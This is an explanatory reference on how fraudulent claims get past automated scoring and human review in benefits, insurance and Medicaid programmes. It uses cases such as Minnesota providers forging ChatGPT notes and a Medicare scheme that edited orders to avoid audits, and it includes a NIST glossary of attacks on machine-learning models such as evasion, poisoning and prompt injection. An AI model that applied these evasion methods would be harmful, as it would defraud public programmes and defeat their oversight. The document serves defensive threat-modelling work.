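# Adversarial inputs that get past human review in fraud detection and public benefits

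## How automated decisions and human review work together

Public agencies, banks and insurers receive far more claims than their staff could read, so software sorts them first. It compares each claim with other records, estimates how likely it is to be false, and passes some claims to a person. The rest go through without anyone opening them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is one of the better documented examples. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, estimates in its *Report on Accounts* (2026) that the DWP overpaid about £9.9 billion, or 3.2%, of the £311.2 billion it spent on benefits and state pensions in 2025-26.

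Some people who make false claims know that software will process them first. An adversarial input is a claim, record or document that someone has deliberately shaped to make an automated system decide wrongly. The term comes from machine learning research, but these inputs can be crude, such as an unemployment claim that lists an employer invented to satisfy an automated check. Agencies rely on human review, in which a person checks a case before or after the automated decision takes effect, to catch what the software misses. Whether reviewers catch it depends largely on when in the process they see the case and what information they can examine.

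### One claim, from intake to audit

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion. It once required every claimant to attend an appointment where staff verified their circumstances before it paid an advance. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the software it now uses, says automated controls have allowed a more targeted approach. The stages below follow a request for an advance, using American programmes as examples where the British documents lack detail.

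At intake, the agency has only the applicant's statements about income, household and bank account. At each later step, the agency either checks those statements or assumes they are true.

The identity check comes next. For American unemployment insurance, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 22-21, Change 2* (2023) describes the strongest method as "evidence-based" verification. The applicant presents an official document, shows control of a device or account that belongs to the identity, or gives biometric information. The Department of Labor does not require this of everyone, but states must at a minimum use data to select the claims that need it, so some selection happens long before a caseworker opens a file. A successful check establishes only who is claiming, not whether that person has a job.

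Data matching compares an applicant's entries with records from other sources. In the federal marketplace for subsidised health insurance in the United States, an automated hub checks Social Security numbers and estimated incomes against government records. If they disagree, the system asks the applicant for documents, according to *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Unemployment agencies use a separate hub to compare claims across states. NASWA's *Integrity Data Hub (IDH)* reports 278.3 million identity lookups by December 2025. For each claimant, the hub gives the state an identity score with up to five reasons for it and lists the other states that hold the same data, according to Route Fifty's *Data matching flags suspicious unemployment claims* (2021).

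Data matching is good at finding contradictions and repetitions but much weaker on facts that no database holds. Cash work or a live-in partner that a claimant has not declared, for example, may not contradict any record. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the main causes of Universal Credit overpayments in 2024-25 were income from work that claimants had not fully declared (£1,621 million, mostly among the self-employed), undeclared partners (£1,164 million) and undeclared financial assets (£938 million).

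DWP assesses requests for advances with a machine-learning model that it trained on past requests and their outcomes. The model uses live claim data to produce a risk score, which is the probability that a request is fraudulent. DWP later adds caseworkers' decisions to the training data. This helps the model improve, but if a caseworker approved a false request, it may enter the training data as an example of a legitimate one.

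When a model scores a request above a threshold, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sends it to a caseworker and holds the payment until the caseworker has reviewed the available information and approved or declined the request. To keep the caseworker's judgement independent of the model, DWP withholds the score, does not disclose that the model made the referral, and mixes in control cases. However, DWP's computer systems do not let staff view everything the department holds about a claimant at once. At one service centre, the National Audit Office also found several formats for entering an address, which made it harder to match records for the same person.

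If the caseworker approves a request, the money is paid a median of one day later than for requests that nobody reviewed. Other programmes pay before the evidence arrives. In late 2024, GAO submitted four fictitious applications for subsidised health cover. The marketplace requested documents, but the deadlines fell after the end of the insurance year, and all four applicants received cover in the meantime.

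Checks continue after payment. DWP's agents review existing Universal Credit claims by asking for evidence and interviewing claimants by telephone. They completed 924,000 of these reviews in 2024-25 and found 20% of the claims incorrect. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* describes a separate check, in which a specialist team examines a sample of claims so that the department can estimate its total losses. In the United States, investigators use verified data to reconstruct how sampled unemployment insurance claims were handled, and they record what caused each error and who was responsible, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet*. Some late checks depend on the claimant taking part. For example, recipients of the American health subsidy have to reconcile it on their tax returns, which fictitious people do not file, as GAO points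 out.

DWP describes the ultimate safeguard in the advances process as "always a human intervention and decision". The same document compares payment times with those of requests that are "approved automatically". Both statements can be true only if the promise of a human decision covers just the requests that the software refers. No applicant loses an advance because of the model's score alone, which protects honest people and is required by law in some places. However, the safeguard does not protect the agency against a false request with a low score, because that request can be approved without human review.

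### Cards and insurance

A card issuer's software has to approve or decline a payment within seconds, while the shop's terminal waits, so no analyst can take part in the decision. Analysts work afterwards, through a queue of alerts on transactions or accounts that the software has marked as suspicious. An analyst who confirms fraud can block the card to prevent the next payment, but recovering the payment that raised the alert is a separate and harder job. Analysts may not reach every alert in the queue, and if no one opens an alert, the transaction has in effect had no human review.

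Card issuers learn fairly soon about much of the fraud their software misses, because cardholders read their statements and complain about purchases they did not make. Benefit agencies mostly lack this advantage, since nobody complains about a claim in the name of a person who does not exist. Insurance claims usually fall between the two. An insurer may pay a small routine claim automatically and send a large or odd one to an adjuster, who can ask for invoices or an inspection before the insurer pays.

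### Fraud, honest error and official error

Many wrong payments involve no attacker. DWP records an overpayment as fraud when a claimant gave inaccurate or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and the department suspects fraudulent intent. Claimant error is the same conduct without fraudulent intent. Official error means that DWP, a local authority or the tax authority caused the wrong payment through an action, delay or mistaken assessment. For 2025-26, the National Audit Office reports estimated overpayments of £6.8 billion from fraud, £2.0 billion from claimant error and £1.1 billion from official error.

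When claimants misreport income from another benefit, DWP records some of these cases as claimant error, even though its own records show what other benefits the person receives. The National Audit Office has argued since 2018-19 that these are official errors. Its position seems more useful here, because a dishonest claimant could exploit a process that ignores figures in DWP's own files, regardless of who is blamed for the honest mistakes.

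The £6.8 billion also does not measure adversarial inputs. A claimant who deliberately fails to report that a partner has moved in is committing fraud but has not designed anything to mislead software. The published categories do not separate this kind of fraud from claims designed to pass automated checks.

A false approval occurs when the agency accepts a claim it should have refused. Honest mistakes by claimants and errors by officials can also cause false approvals. Many overpayments are not false approvals, because the claimant was entitled to a smaller amount. In the example that follows, "false" means deliberately false.

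### Two failures at once

A false claim succeeds only if the software accepts it, or at least fails to stop it, and no person corrects the result. Reviewers may never see the claim because it was not routed to them, or they may see it and pass it, for reasons that range from convincing documents to time pressure. Only in the second case has the software raised a suspicion that a person could act on.

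An oversight gap is a type of false claim that the software accepts and human reviewers either never see or fail to catch. It differs from a tired reviewer's single mistake because the next claim of the same design will also get through, so an attacker who finds a gap can keep using it.

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are false. Routing sends 600 of the false claims to review. Reviewers have a catch rate of 70%, meaning they identify 70% of the false claims they see, so they stop 420 and approve 180. The other 400 never reach them, and the agency pays 580 false claims in all.

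Now suppose attackers learn to shape their claims so that routing selects only 200 of the 1,000. The reviewers are as good as before and stop 140 of those. The agency pays the 60 they miss and the 800 they never see, a total of 860. Perfect reviewers would reduce that total only to 800.

The agency pays *F* × (1 − *r* × *c*) false claims, where *F* is the number of false claims, *r* is the share of them sent to review, and *c* is the reviewers' catch rate. The table also includes a case in which attackers leave routing unchanged but lower the catch rate to about 23% by deceiving reviewers, for instance with better documents.

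| Situation | False claims reviewed | Caught | Seen and passed | Never seen | Total paid | Total paid if reviewers were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 600 | 420 | 180 | 400 | 580 | 400 |
| Attack on routing | 200 | 140 | 60 | 800 | 860 | 800 |
| Attack on reviewers | 600 | 140 | 460 | 400 | 860 | 400 |

Under either attack, the agency pays 860 fraudulent claims and detects 140, down from 420, but the remedies have little in common. Better training or better documents for reviewers could catch up to 460 more fraudulent claims if the attack was on reviewers, but at most 60 if it was on routing. A manager who has only the count of detected frauds cannot tell which attack is under way. The manager also cannot tell whether there is an attack at all, because the count would fall by the same two thirds if two thirds of the fraudsters had given up.

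Real agencies are often in this position. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to Parliament from DWP's most senior official, reports that over three years caseworkers rejected around 7,000 advance requests that the model had marked as high risk, which saved less than £5 million. Schofield also acknowledges that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent, so it knows the equivalent of the 420 in the example but not the 1,000. DWP's estimate of its loss on advances in 2024-25 ranges from zero to £60 million.

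DWP also reports that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the tool, cites this among the reasons for keeping it in use. This is a fair reason, since reviewers' time is scarce and the model directs it better than chance would. But the comparison covers only the claims that reach reviewers, so the model could still miss most of the fraud. In the example, 1% of all claims are false. If the model sent reviewers 3,000 claims and 3% were false, that rate would be three times the rate in a random sample, but reviewers would see only 90 of the 1,000 false claims.

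In 2024-25, DWP recorded £1.35 billion of newly identified Universal Credit overpayments, far less than the £6.35 billion it estimated for the year. Both figures include honest mistakes, but they do not measure exactly the same thing, because an overpayment found in one year may have begun earlier. But DWP bases the estimate on a sample and cannot identify the claims behind most of the money.

Sending the 400 unseen claims to review may stop fewer of them than the reviewers' 70% catch rate suggests. That rate comes from claims that looked suspicious enough to be sent to review, and a claim that resembles an ordinary one closely enough to get a low score may look ordinary to a person too. If reviewers caught 70% of the 400, the total paid would fall from 580 to 300, but if they caught only 40%, the agency would still pay 420.

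## Documented cases of false claims that passed review

Court records and audits describe several large frauds in which false claims got past both an automated process and the people meant to check it. They contain little about the software, because a prosecutor has to prove that a claim was false but doesn't have to show how a computer scored it. They contain much more about what information reviewers had and how the fraud was eventually discovered.

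### Minnesota's housing programme

In July 2020 Minnesota began Housing Stabilization Services (HSS), which was meant to help people with disabilities, including older people and people with mental illnesses or addictions, find and keep a home. Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid private providers for this help. The providers, who did not need a licence, billed for consultations, support before and after a move, and moving expenses.

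Anthony Jefferson and Lester Brown, who lived in Philadelphia, heard that a Minnesota Medicaid programme was a good way to make money. They registered companies in the state, flew in to sign up people at homeless shelters and subsidised housing, and billed for help they never gave. From February 2022 to June 2025 they took about $3.5 million in the names of about 230 people, according to *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud* (2026), a statement from the IRS, which helped investigate the case. Both men pleaded guilty to wire fraud on 9 February 2026.

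Claims like these easily pass automated checks. The clients were real people on Medicaid and the companies had enrolled as providers, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong. The claims falsely said that someone had helped the client, and no database records whether that happened. The IRS (2025) noted when it announced the first charges over the programme that providers could be paid without submitting notes of their work. They did have to keep such notes, according to the IRS's *Six additional defendants charged, one defendant pleads guilty in ongoing fraud schemes* (2025), so an insurer could ask for them later.

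When some insurers asked for supporting records, Jefferson and Brown sent client notes generated with ChatGPT and invented emails about their clients. Jefferson had also made up employees and signed notes in their names. A reviewer would therefore have had a bill, a supporting note, a signature and perhaps some correspondence, all supplied by the company under question. Unless the reviewer contacted the client, they could only check these documents against one another.

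Prosecutors say the notes were meant to conceal the fraud, but they have not published how the insurers assessed them. The billing continued until June 2025. Reviewers may have found the notes convincing, or they may have recorded that the notes had arrived without reading them closely. These are different problems for an agency that wants to prevent a repeat, and the guilty pleas do not establish which one the insurers had.

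In a second, similar case, four men who ran a company called Brilliant Minds Services signed up about 350 people and stole about $2.2 million between April 2022 and April 2025. When asked for proof, they too fabricated records with ChatGPT, according to the Justice Department's *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud*. All four pleaded guilty in July 2026. In 2024, their company was one of the ten highest-billing providers in the programme.

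The Justice Department calls the use of AI in such schemes a "burgeoning trend". The Minnesota cases only weakly support this claim, since both come from one programme that other people were defrauding without AI. Both schemes began months before ChatGPT became publicly available in November 2022. Prosecutors allege that the owner of another provider, Leo Human Services, trained employees to write false notes to have ready for an audit. They also allege that a company called Foundation First was in the business of producing fake paperwork for the programme, and that other providers used it.

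A New York case, which also predates ChatGPT, shows the same thing. In early 2022, insurers asked ClearMD, a clinic business that billed for Covid-19 tests, for records to support its claims, and staff were told to write software that would fabricate test results and visit notes. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the defendant, Rashan, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to making false statements, with sentencing set for September 2026. A language model makes forged notes cheaper and lets someone without programmers produce them in quantity. In Minnesota, however, claims had usually been paid before anyone asked for a note.

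Software could have found some of the alleged frauds from the bills alone, without any notes. A grand jury indicted the owner of SafeLodgings in December 2025. He allegedly billed for the same employees helping several clients in the same one- or two-hour blocks. He also claimed to have personally worked more than 3,600 billable hours in 2024, or about ten hours a day with no day off. He left the country after federal agents served a subpoena for the company's records, and the charges remain unproven.

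### How the Minnesota fraud came out

The fullest timeline is in a 2026 report by a committee of the Minnesota House of Representatives. The report is openly biased against the state's governor, and its dates are more useful than its conclusions. It records warnings from county employees and honest providers in late 2023. In March 2024 Hennepin Health, a county-run health plan, told the state's Department of Human Services about suspicious bills from the programme's largest biller. The plan had found unusually high hours, duplicated logs, and charges for clients who already had homes or were in prison or hospital.

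Hennepin Health's reviewers did catch false claims. The plan ended its relationship with the provider in late 2024, after the provider's employees admitted to falsified logs and $141,435 of overbilling. But providers that the plan suspended or dropped could still bill the state through other health plans. In May 2024, a Hennepin Health manager asked whether the plan's complaints were reaching the department's own fraud investigators and was told they were not. One plan's reviewers can be very good and still do little for the programme if their findings don't reach other plans or the department's investigators.

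The local television station KARE 11 began reporting on the programme in May 2025, after people noticed that companies they had never heard of were billing for services in their names. Clients can catch false claims this way, as cardholders do by reading their statements, only if they can see the bills and have no reason to keep quiet. Clients who have taken money are a much less reliable safeguard. In a separate Minnesota programme for children with autism, prosecutors allege that one provider paid parents monthly cash kickbacks, which rose with the amount of service the state authorised for the child. County employees also reported that housing providers had paid people in shelters $50 to fill in forms.

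The FBI raided providers in July 2025. In *Important notice regarding future of Housing Stabilization Services*, the Minnesota Department of Human Services attributed the discovery of "large-scale fraud" to data analysis and investigation by its own inspector general. The committee credits outsiders. Both accounts can be partly right. By the committee's timeline, people outside the department raised the alarm well before the department used billing data to identify suspect providers, which it did once the raids had begun. The data then helped establish how far the fraud extended.

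The total loss is uncertain. Officials had expected the programme to cost about $2.6 million a year. It paid out $21 million in 2021, $42 million in 2022, $74 million in 2023, $104 million in 2024 and $61 million in the first half of 2025, about $302 million in all. By August 2025 the state had suspended payments to 77 providers that had received more than $88 million. That is under a third of the $302 million, although the committee calls it the overwhelming majority of the programme's payments. The suspensions rest on allegations, and some of those providers' bills may have been genuine. The two cases that involved ChatGPT account for about $5.7 million.

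Minnesota closed the programme in October 2025. According to FOX 9's *'Fraud tourists' plead guilty to Minnesota Medicaid scheme*, Jefferson's plea agreement provides for 5 to 6½ years in prison and Brown's for 3½ to 4½, though a judge will decide. No sentence for either man appears to be public yet, and at the end of July 2026 the court had not set dates for the four men from Brilliant Minds. McClallen (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Twin Cities Pair Pleads Guilty to Defrauding Housing Stabilization Program*, that two more men had admitted taking over $500,000 from the programme.

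### Pandemic unemployment insurance

The US Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) in March 2020 for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover. For the first nine months, claimants certified their own eligibility and did not have to submit documents, such as evidence of earnings. They also did not have to verify their identity, according to a Labor Department study reported by the trade publication MeriTalk.

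Initial unemployment claims nationwide rose to ten times their earlier level within three weeks. State computer systems could not handle the volume, and many states lacked automated controls that might have stopped false claims. A reviewer who opened a Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) claim had little to compare with the claimant's own statement. Claimants had not been asked for payslips, so reviewers had none to check for forgery.

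Attackers did not need to be careful to get unemployment claims paid. The Labor Department Office of Inspector General's *OIG Oversight of the Unemployment Insurance Program* describes one claim filed from a three-bedroom house. It shared its address with 90 other claims and its email address with 145, and the likely fraudsters received more than $1.5 million. In the four states the auditors examined, agencies paid more than 60% of potentially fraudulent claims between late March and the end of September 2020. Likely fraudsters received about one in five dollars of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance paid in those states during the programme's first six months.

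The fraud in these figures is only likely, because investigators found most of the suspect claims by comparing data, and a shared address can belong to a hostel or a large family. Still, 91 claims from a three-bedroom house are hard to explain innocently, and a simple count of claims per address would have flagged them. The Labor Department Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19*, an audit of how states used suspicious email accounts to identify fraud, attributes $16.3 billion of payments to such accounts, out of $45.6 billion paid in four areas of high fraud risk.

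Some of the weaknesses were in the states' own forms and procedures. In June 2020 the Labor Department told one state that its form for continuing PUA claims had no question about whether the claimant was able and available to work. By then the state had paid more than $4 billion. Another state had no procedure for recalculating a weekly benefit when a claimant failed to prove past earnings. It said it would correct this by the end of August, and by then it had paid more than $25 billion. Neither state had collected or used the information needed to tell which claimants qualified, though most of the money may have gone to people who did.

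States had good reason to accept self-certification because it was faster. Even with it, more than six million Americans waited a month or longer for pandemic benefits in the year after Congress acted. Requiring documents from the first day would have made some honest people wait even longer. Congress added a document requirement at the end of 2020, after much of the fraud had taken place.

Estimates of the cost across all unemployment programmes vary by tens of billions of dollars. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a federal oversight body, cites the Government Accountability Office's estimate that $100 billion to $135 billion of the more than $888 billion paid was lost to fraud. The Labor Department's inspector general estimates improper payments, which include honest and official errors, at $191 billion or more. That estimate uses an error rate that the department measured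 without Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA). The department later found a higher rate, 35.9%, in PUA.

### California's flagged claims

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) lost money to false claims even though it could identify suspicious ones. In the first four months of the pandemic, it was flagging as many as 1,000 claims a day but had two people to review them and stop the payments, according to the Associated Press (2021). On the busiest days, each reviewer would have had about a minute per claim, assuming an eight-hour day without breaks. EDD automated the work in July 2020.

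A manager who looked only at the flags could have thought the controls were working. The share of false claims sent to review may have been respectable, but the share caught was almost certainly low, because even careful reviewers could not open most of the files.

EDD also weakened its own controls. The California State Auditor (2021), Elaine Howle, found that the department did not assess whether its many fraud tools worked. During the pandemic, it removed a safeguard against improper payments "without fully understanding the significance of the safeguard", Howle wrote in a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021). In the four months the safeguard was off, EDD paid $1 billion to claimants whose identities it already had concerns about, according to a summary from the California State Auditor.

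Other claims aroused no suspicion because EDD did not check all incoming claims against prison records, which were held elsewhere in government. It paid roughly $810 million to 45,000 incarcerated claimants, an average of $18,000 each. The fraud required no sophisticated attack. Claimants only had to leave out the fact that they were in prison, and EDD's system could not detect the omission.

Howle's audit estimated likely fraudulent payments at $10.4 billion between March and December 2020. The federal inspector general had warned EDD about fraud in May. The department eventually directed Bank of America to freeze 344,000 accounts, but it had no plan for helping legitimate claimants whose accounts were frozen.

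### Records shaped to avoid an audit

In most of these cases the attackers exploited absent or overwhelmed checks. A Medicare fraud that ended in a 15-year prison sentence was closer to a deliberate attack on routing. Gary Cox ran DMERx, an internet platform that generated false doctors' orders for braces, pain creams and other items. Telemedicine companies paid doctors to sign the orders after a brief phone call with the patient or no contact at all. Suppliers used the orders to bill Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and other insurers for more than $1 billion, and received more than $360 million.

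According to evidence at Cox's trial, the conspirators removed what one of them called "dangerous words" from the orders because those words might have led Medicare to audit the suppliers. The Justice Department's *CEO of Health Care Software Company Sentenced for $1B Fraud Conspiracy* does not explain what the words were or whether software or staff would have reacted to them. If software selected which suppliers to audit, the edited orders fit the definition of an adversarial input.

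A human reviewer would also have had difficulty finding fault with the orders. The doctors and their signatures were real, so a reviewer could have confirmed that a doctor had signed an order and still not known that it falsely claimed an examination. Only the patient or the doctor, who had taken money to sign, could have corrected the claim.

Patients' own words may be no safer as evidence if the claimant supplies them. In June 2025 prosecutors in Illinois charged five people over a $703 million Medicare scheme. According to CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, defendants allegedly used AI to create recordings of patients agreeing to receive products. If the allegation is true, a reviewer who asked for proof of consent would have heard what sounded like the patient giving it.

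### Sorting the failures

False claims can succeed because routing never sends them to a reviewer, because a reviewer relies on forged evidence, or because someone approves them without properly checking them. Several of these frauds involved more than one of these failures. In Minnesota, the programme first paid claims without asking for notes, and when insurers later asked for them, it received forged ones.

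| Case | Main failure | What reviewers had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota housing, at payment | No real check | A bill, without notes of the work |
| Minnesota housing, after insurers asked | Forged evidence | Notes and emails from the provider |
| ClearMD | Forged evidence | Fabricated visit notes and test results |
| Medicare consent recordings (alleged) | Forged evidence | Audio supplied by the claimant |
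| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance in 2020 | No real check | The claimant's own certification |
| California's flagged claims | No real check | Far more files than two people could read |
| California's incarcerated claimants | Never routed | Nothing, for claims not matched with prison records |
| DMERx | Records edited to avoid routing | Orders with real signatures and false contents |

The largest losses in the table came from claims that received no real check. A better fraud model would have helped California little while only two people were reading its output, and no model could have compared PUA claimants' earnings with evidence that the programme did not collect. The forged-evidence cases involved less money but are more worrying for an agency that already has working controls, because someone became suspicious and asked for proof, and the attacker could supply it.

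In machine learning research, an attacker with access to a model, or to a close copy of it, can calculate which changes to an input will alter the result. None of the cases in this section involved such a calculation, and there appears to be no public case of anyone doing this to a fraud model used for benefits, bank payments or insurance claims. The people who deleted "dangerous words" from doctors' orders also wanted to alter the result, but as far as the trial evidence shows, they relied on their beliefs about what auditors look for.

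The absence of documented cases is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that adversarial attacks are rare, since attackers had much easier ways to get false claims approved. A claim computed to receive a low fraud score would look to the agency like any other low-scoring claim. If investigators later caught the claimant through other evidence, such as a bank record or an informant, they could prove the fraud without learning how the claim had been prepared.

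The whole list is skewed towards frauds that somebody eventually caught. Most came to light because they were large, repetitive or careless. Brilliant Minds was among the biggest billers in its programme, and the unemployment claimants used one email address more than a hundred times. Even so, the two Minnesota schemes that used ChatGPT each lasted about three years. Smaller and more varied frauds would give investigators less to find, so documented cases probably make attackers look clumsier than they are. The public knows about GAO's fictitious health insurance applicants, for instance, only because GAO invented them.

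## Writing a threat model for the whole decision process

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want, know and can afford, and where they could succeed. Engineers often write one for a single piece of software, but a threat model for a benefit or insurance scheme has to cover every step from application to audit, because the weakest point may lie outside the software, as it did in California.

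The work has six steps:

1. Draw the path of a case, including the routes that skip steps.
2. Mark who supplies each piece of information and who can change it later.
3. List the possible attackers: single claimants, organised groups, service providers, brokers and insiders.
4. Write down what each of them wants, knows and can spend.
5. Find the points where a false claim meets no independent check.
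6. Rank those points by likely loss and, separately, by harm to claimants.

### GAO's Fraud Risk Framework

American federal agencies are already supposed to do something close to this. GAO's *A Framework for Managing Fraud Risks in Federal Programs* (2015) sets out practices that GAO collected from focus groups of antifraud professionals, interviews and published research. Its four components are commit, assess, design and implement, and evaluate and adapt.

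In the first component, commitment, managers build a culture that takes fraud seriously and give a named unit the authority to lead the work. A threat model belongs mainly to the second component, assessment, in which managers estimate the likelihood and impact of each fraud risk in their own programme, decide how much risk they will tolerate, and examine whether existing controls suit the risks. They then rank the residual risks, which are those that remain despite the controls, and record the result in a "fraud risk profile". In the third component they write a strategy with specific controls for the ranked risks, and in the fourth they measure the results and adjust their approach.

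Congress gave the framework legal backing in 2016, when it told the White House's budget office to build these practices into its guidelines for agencies. GAO explains that Congress kept the requirement when it later replaced the law. Compliance is patchy. In July 2026, GAO's *Combating Fraud* reviewed 20 of the largest federally funded programmes that states administer. Agencies had identified fraud risks and ranked them by likelihood for only five. For ten, including Medicaid, they had identified some risks without estimating their likelihood, and for the other five they provided no assessment.

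One of those five was the main federal housing voucher programme. Officials said the programme did not need a fraud assessment in 2025 because it was already assessed for improper payments. GAO disagreed. An estimate of improper payments can be accurate without showing who might cheat the programme or how.

Agencies also struggle to learn from what they find. GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026), a technical appendix to the framework, cites a 2023 survey of 24 federal agencies. A third did not regularly monitor or evaluate their antifraud work, and half did not regularly make changes based on evaluation results.

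### Drawing the path

The *Fraud Control Testing Framework* (2026), issued by the International Public Sector Fraud Forum and Britain's Public Sector Fraud Authority, recommends asking what starts each step in a process, who does it, when, and why it exists. A step that exists to stop fraud is a control. Written procedures often differ from what staff do, so the people mapping the process need to sit with frontline staff, who will probably know of undocumented controls and workarounds.

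The map should include telephone and paper applications, changes after approval, and whatever happens when the normal route fails. In GAO's undercover tests of the American health insurance marketplace, brokers submitted two of the four fictitious applications in late 2024, and their systems marked the applicants' Social Security numbers as unverified. Both brokers then phoned the marketplace's call centre, without the applicant on the line, and got the applications through. A map of the website alone would have included the block on unverified numbers but missed the way around it by phone.

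For each piece of information, the team records where it came from and everyone who can alter it. How difficult or expensive it is to alter also matters, especially when choosing what a scoring model should rely on. For example, health insurance brokers can change a customer's application or plan after enrolment with the customer's consent. GAO found at least 160,000 applications for 2024, or 1.5% of those it examined, with changes that the customer had probably not authorised. It inferred this from three or more brokers or agents acting on one application for the same start date, which is suspicious but does not prove misconduct in each case.

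In July 2024 CMS, the agency that runs the marketplace, began blocking changes by brokers who were not already associated with a customer's enrolment. A new broker needed a three-way call with the customer and the call centre, unless the customer made the change alone. But an application for new coverage might not trigger that rule. The threat model therefore has to treat new applications and changes to existing enrolments as separate paths, even when the same broker submits both.

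### Who might attack, and with what

A single claimant usually wants one payment, has little money, and knows mainly their own circumstances and what other claimants have told them. That can be enough to get a false claim paid if the lie concerns something no database records. An organised group can make many attempts and compare the claims that were paid with those that were questioned, to learn something about how claims are routed without seeing the software.

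Service providers have an advantage over claimants because they create the records that a reviewer will later ask for. Minnesota's housing providers, for example, could invent both the work and the notes documenting it. Brokers may have no interest in the benefit itself. In the health marketplace, insurers pay them for enrolments, so a broker can profit from enrolling someone who never asked for cover.

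Insiders know which cases get a second look, and some can approve a claim themselves. Those who commit fraud don't always do it for money. GAO lists "benevolent fraud", in which programme staff help ineligible applicants qualify, such as by telling them to falsify an application. GAO also warns that every level through which public money passes adds an entry point for fraud. A threat model for a state programme may therefore need separate entries for the state, its contractors and their subcontractors.

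Public-sector guidance often uses attacker profiles to model threats. The *Fraud Control Testing Framework* includes eight "Fraudster Personas" from Australia's Commonwealth Fraud Prevention Centre: the Reckless, the Deceiver, the Impersonator, the Fabricator, the Coercer, the Exploiter, the Concealer and the Organised. Each represents a way of acting, and one fraudster may use several. Staff go through the process map and ask what each persona could do at each step. For example, the Fabricator might forge a receipt, and the guidance recommends verification and information sharing as countermeasures.

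The personas help officials who have never investigated fraud think like someone who commits it. They are less useful for working out what an attacker knows or can afford. Stopping a Fabricator with one forged payslip takes different controls from stopping one with a thousand, so the team should add the attacker's knowledge and budget to each profile.

### Terms for attacks on machine learning

If a machine-learning model scores claims or reads documents, the threat model should also cover attacks on that model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes standard terms for these attacks. The definitions below paraphrase *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

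| NIST term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Adversarial example | An input that someone has modified so that a model in use misclassifies it or misbehaves |
| Evasion attack | An attack on a model in use by means of adversarial examples |
| Data poisoning | An attack in which the attacker controls part of the data that the model learns from |
| Integrity violation | Forcing a system to work against its purpose and produce the output the attacker wants |
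| Model extraction | Obtaining details of a model's structure or parameters |
| Prompt injection | Exploiting the way an application joins untrusted input to instructions from a more trusted party |
| White-box attack | An attack with full knowledge of the system |
| Black-box attack | An attack with little or no knowledge of the system, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and see results |
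| Gray-box attack | An attack with knowledge between these two |

This reference uses "adversarial input" more broadly than NIST uses "adversarial example", to include claims that mislead a fixed rule or a data match. Most claimants who attack the system would be black-box attackers, and they would work slowly because each attempt is a real claim that may take weeks to get an answer. A supplier's employee or a member of the agency's data team could have gray-box or even white-box knowledge.

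### Checks that are not independent

A check is independent if it relies on information that the attacker neither supplied nor controls. For example, an officer who compares a provider's bill with the same provider's notes has not made an independent check, because the provider supplied both.

Human review, like any other control, can look sound on a map of the decision process and still miss fraud. The *Fraud Control Testing Framework* gives the example of quality assurance that confirms staff completed each step but never looks for false claims. Another example is a letter about a change of bank details, which may arrive too late to stop the payment.

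Caseworkers in one Dutch municipality use a tool called Avola when they decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies benefit law written as software rules, and the caseworker makes the final decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied Avola with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from industrial safety. The analyst names the losses to prevent, maps who controls whom and who reports to whom, lists actions that could be unsafe, and writes scenarios in which those actions lead to a loss. Six people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups annotated a draft map, which the researchers had based largely on the municipality's public register of algorithms.

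In one scenario, a government record about an applicant is out of date, and Avola wrongly recommends refusal. The caseworker thinks of Avola as simply applying the law and accepts the recommendation, so an eligible person loses the benefit. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. De Troya and colleagues suggest that caseworkers may also be short of time and may have to justify any disagreement with Avola to quality assurance staff, which would make it easier to agree.

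The municipality could not have said how often this happened, because it did not track error metrics. In its own assessment of the tool, it described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The supplier may have had better figures. The scenario is hypothetical. The researchers did not report a real refusal of this kind, and none of the eight participants in the wider study was a caseworker.

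The scenario is about an honest applicant, but a fraud team can also consider the reverse, in which someone falsifies a record, the tool recommends payment, and the caseworker agrees. This kind of fraud may be harder to discover, because people who wrongly receive a benefit have no reason to complain.

In the Avola scenario, the caseworker at least sees the case. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) examines the earlier step of deciding what a person will see. Yorke used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, then compared its labels with those of human coders. Across eight set-ups, which varied details such as the examples in the prompt and the form of the answer, accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same review rule to all eight, referring any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person. The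 share referred ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

The default set-up referred 36.0% of answers to human review, and 83.6% of the rest agreed with the human coders. The set-up in which the model reasoned step by step before answering referred only 0.9%, and 68.7% of the rest agreed. On 1,200 questions, that is roughly 125 disagreements that no reviewer would have seen in the first case and 370 in the second, a difference that a manager tracking only accuracy would have missed.

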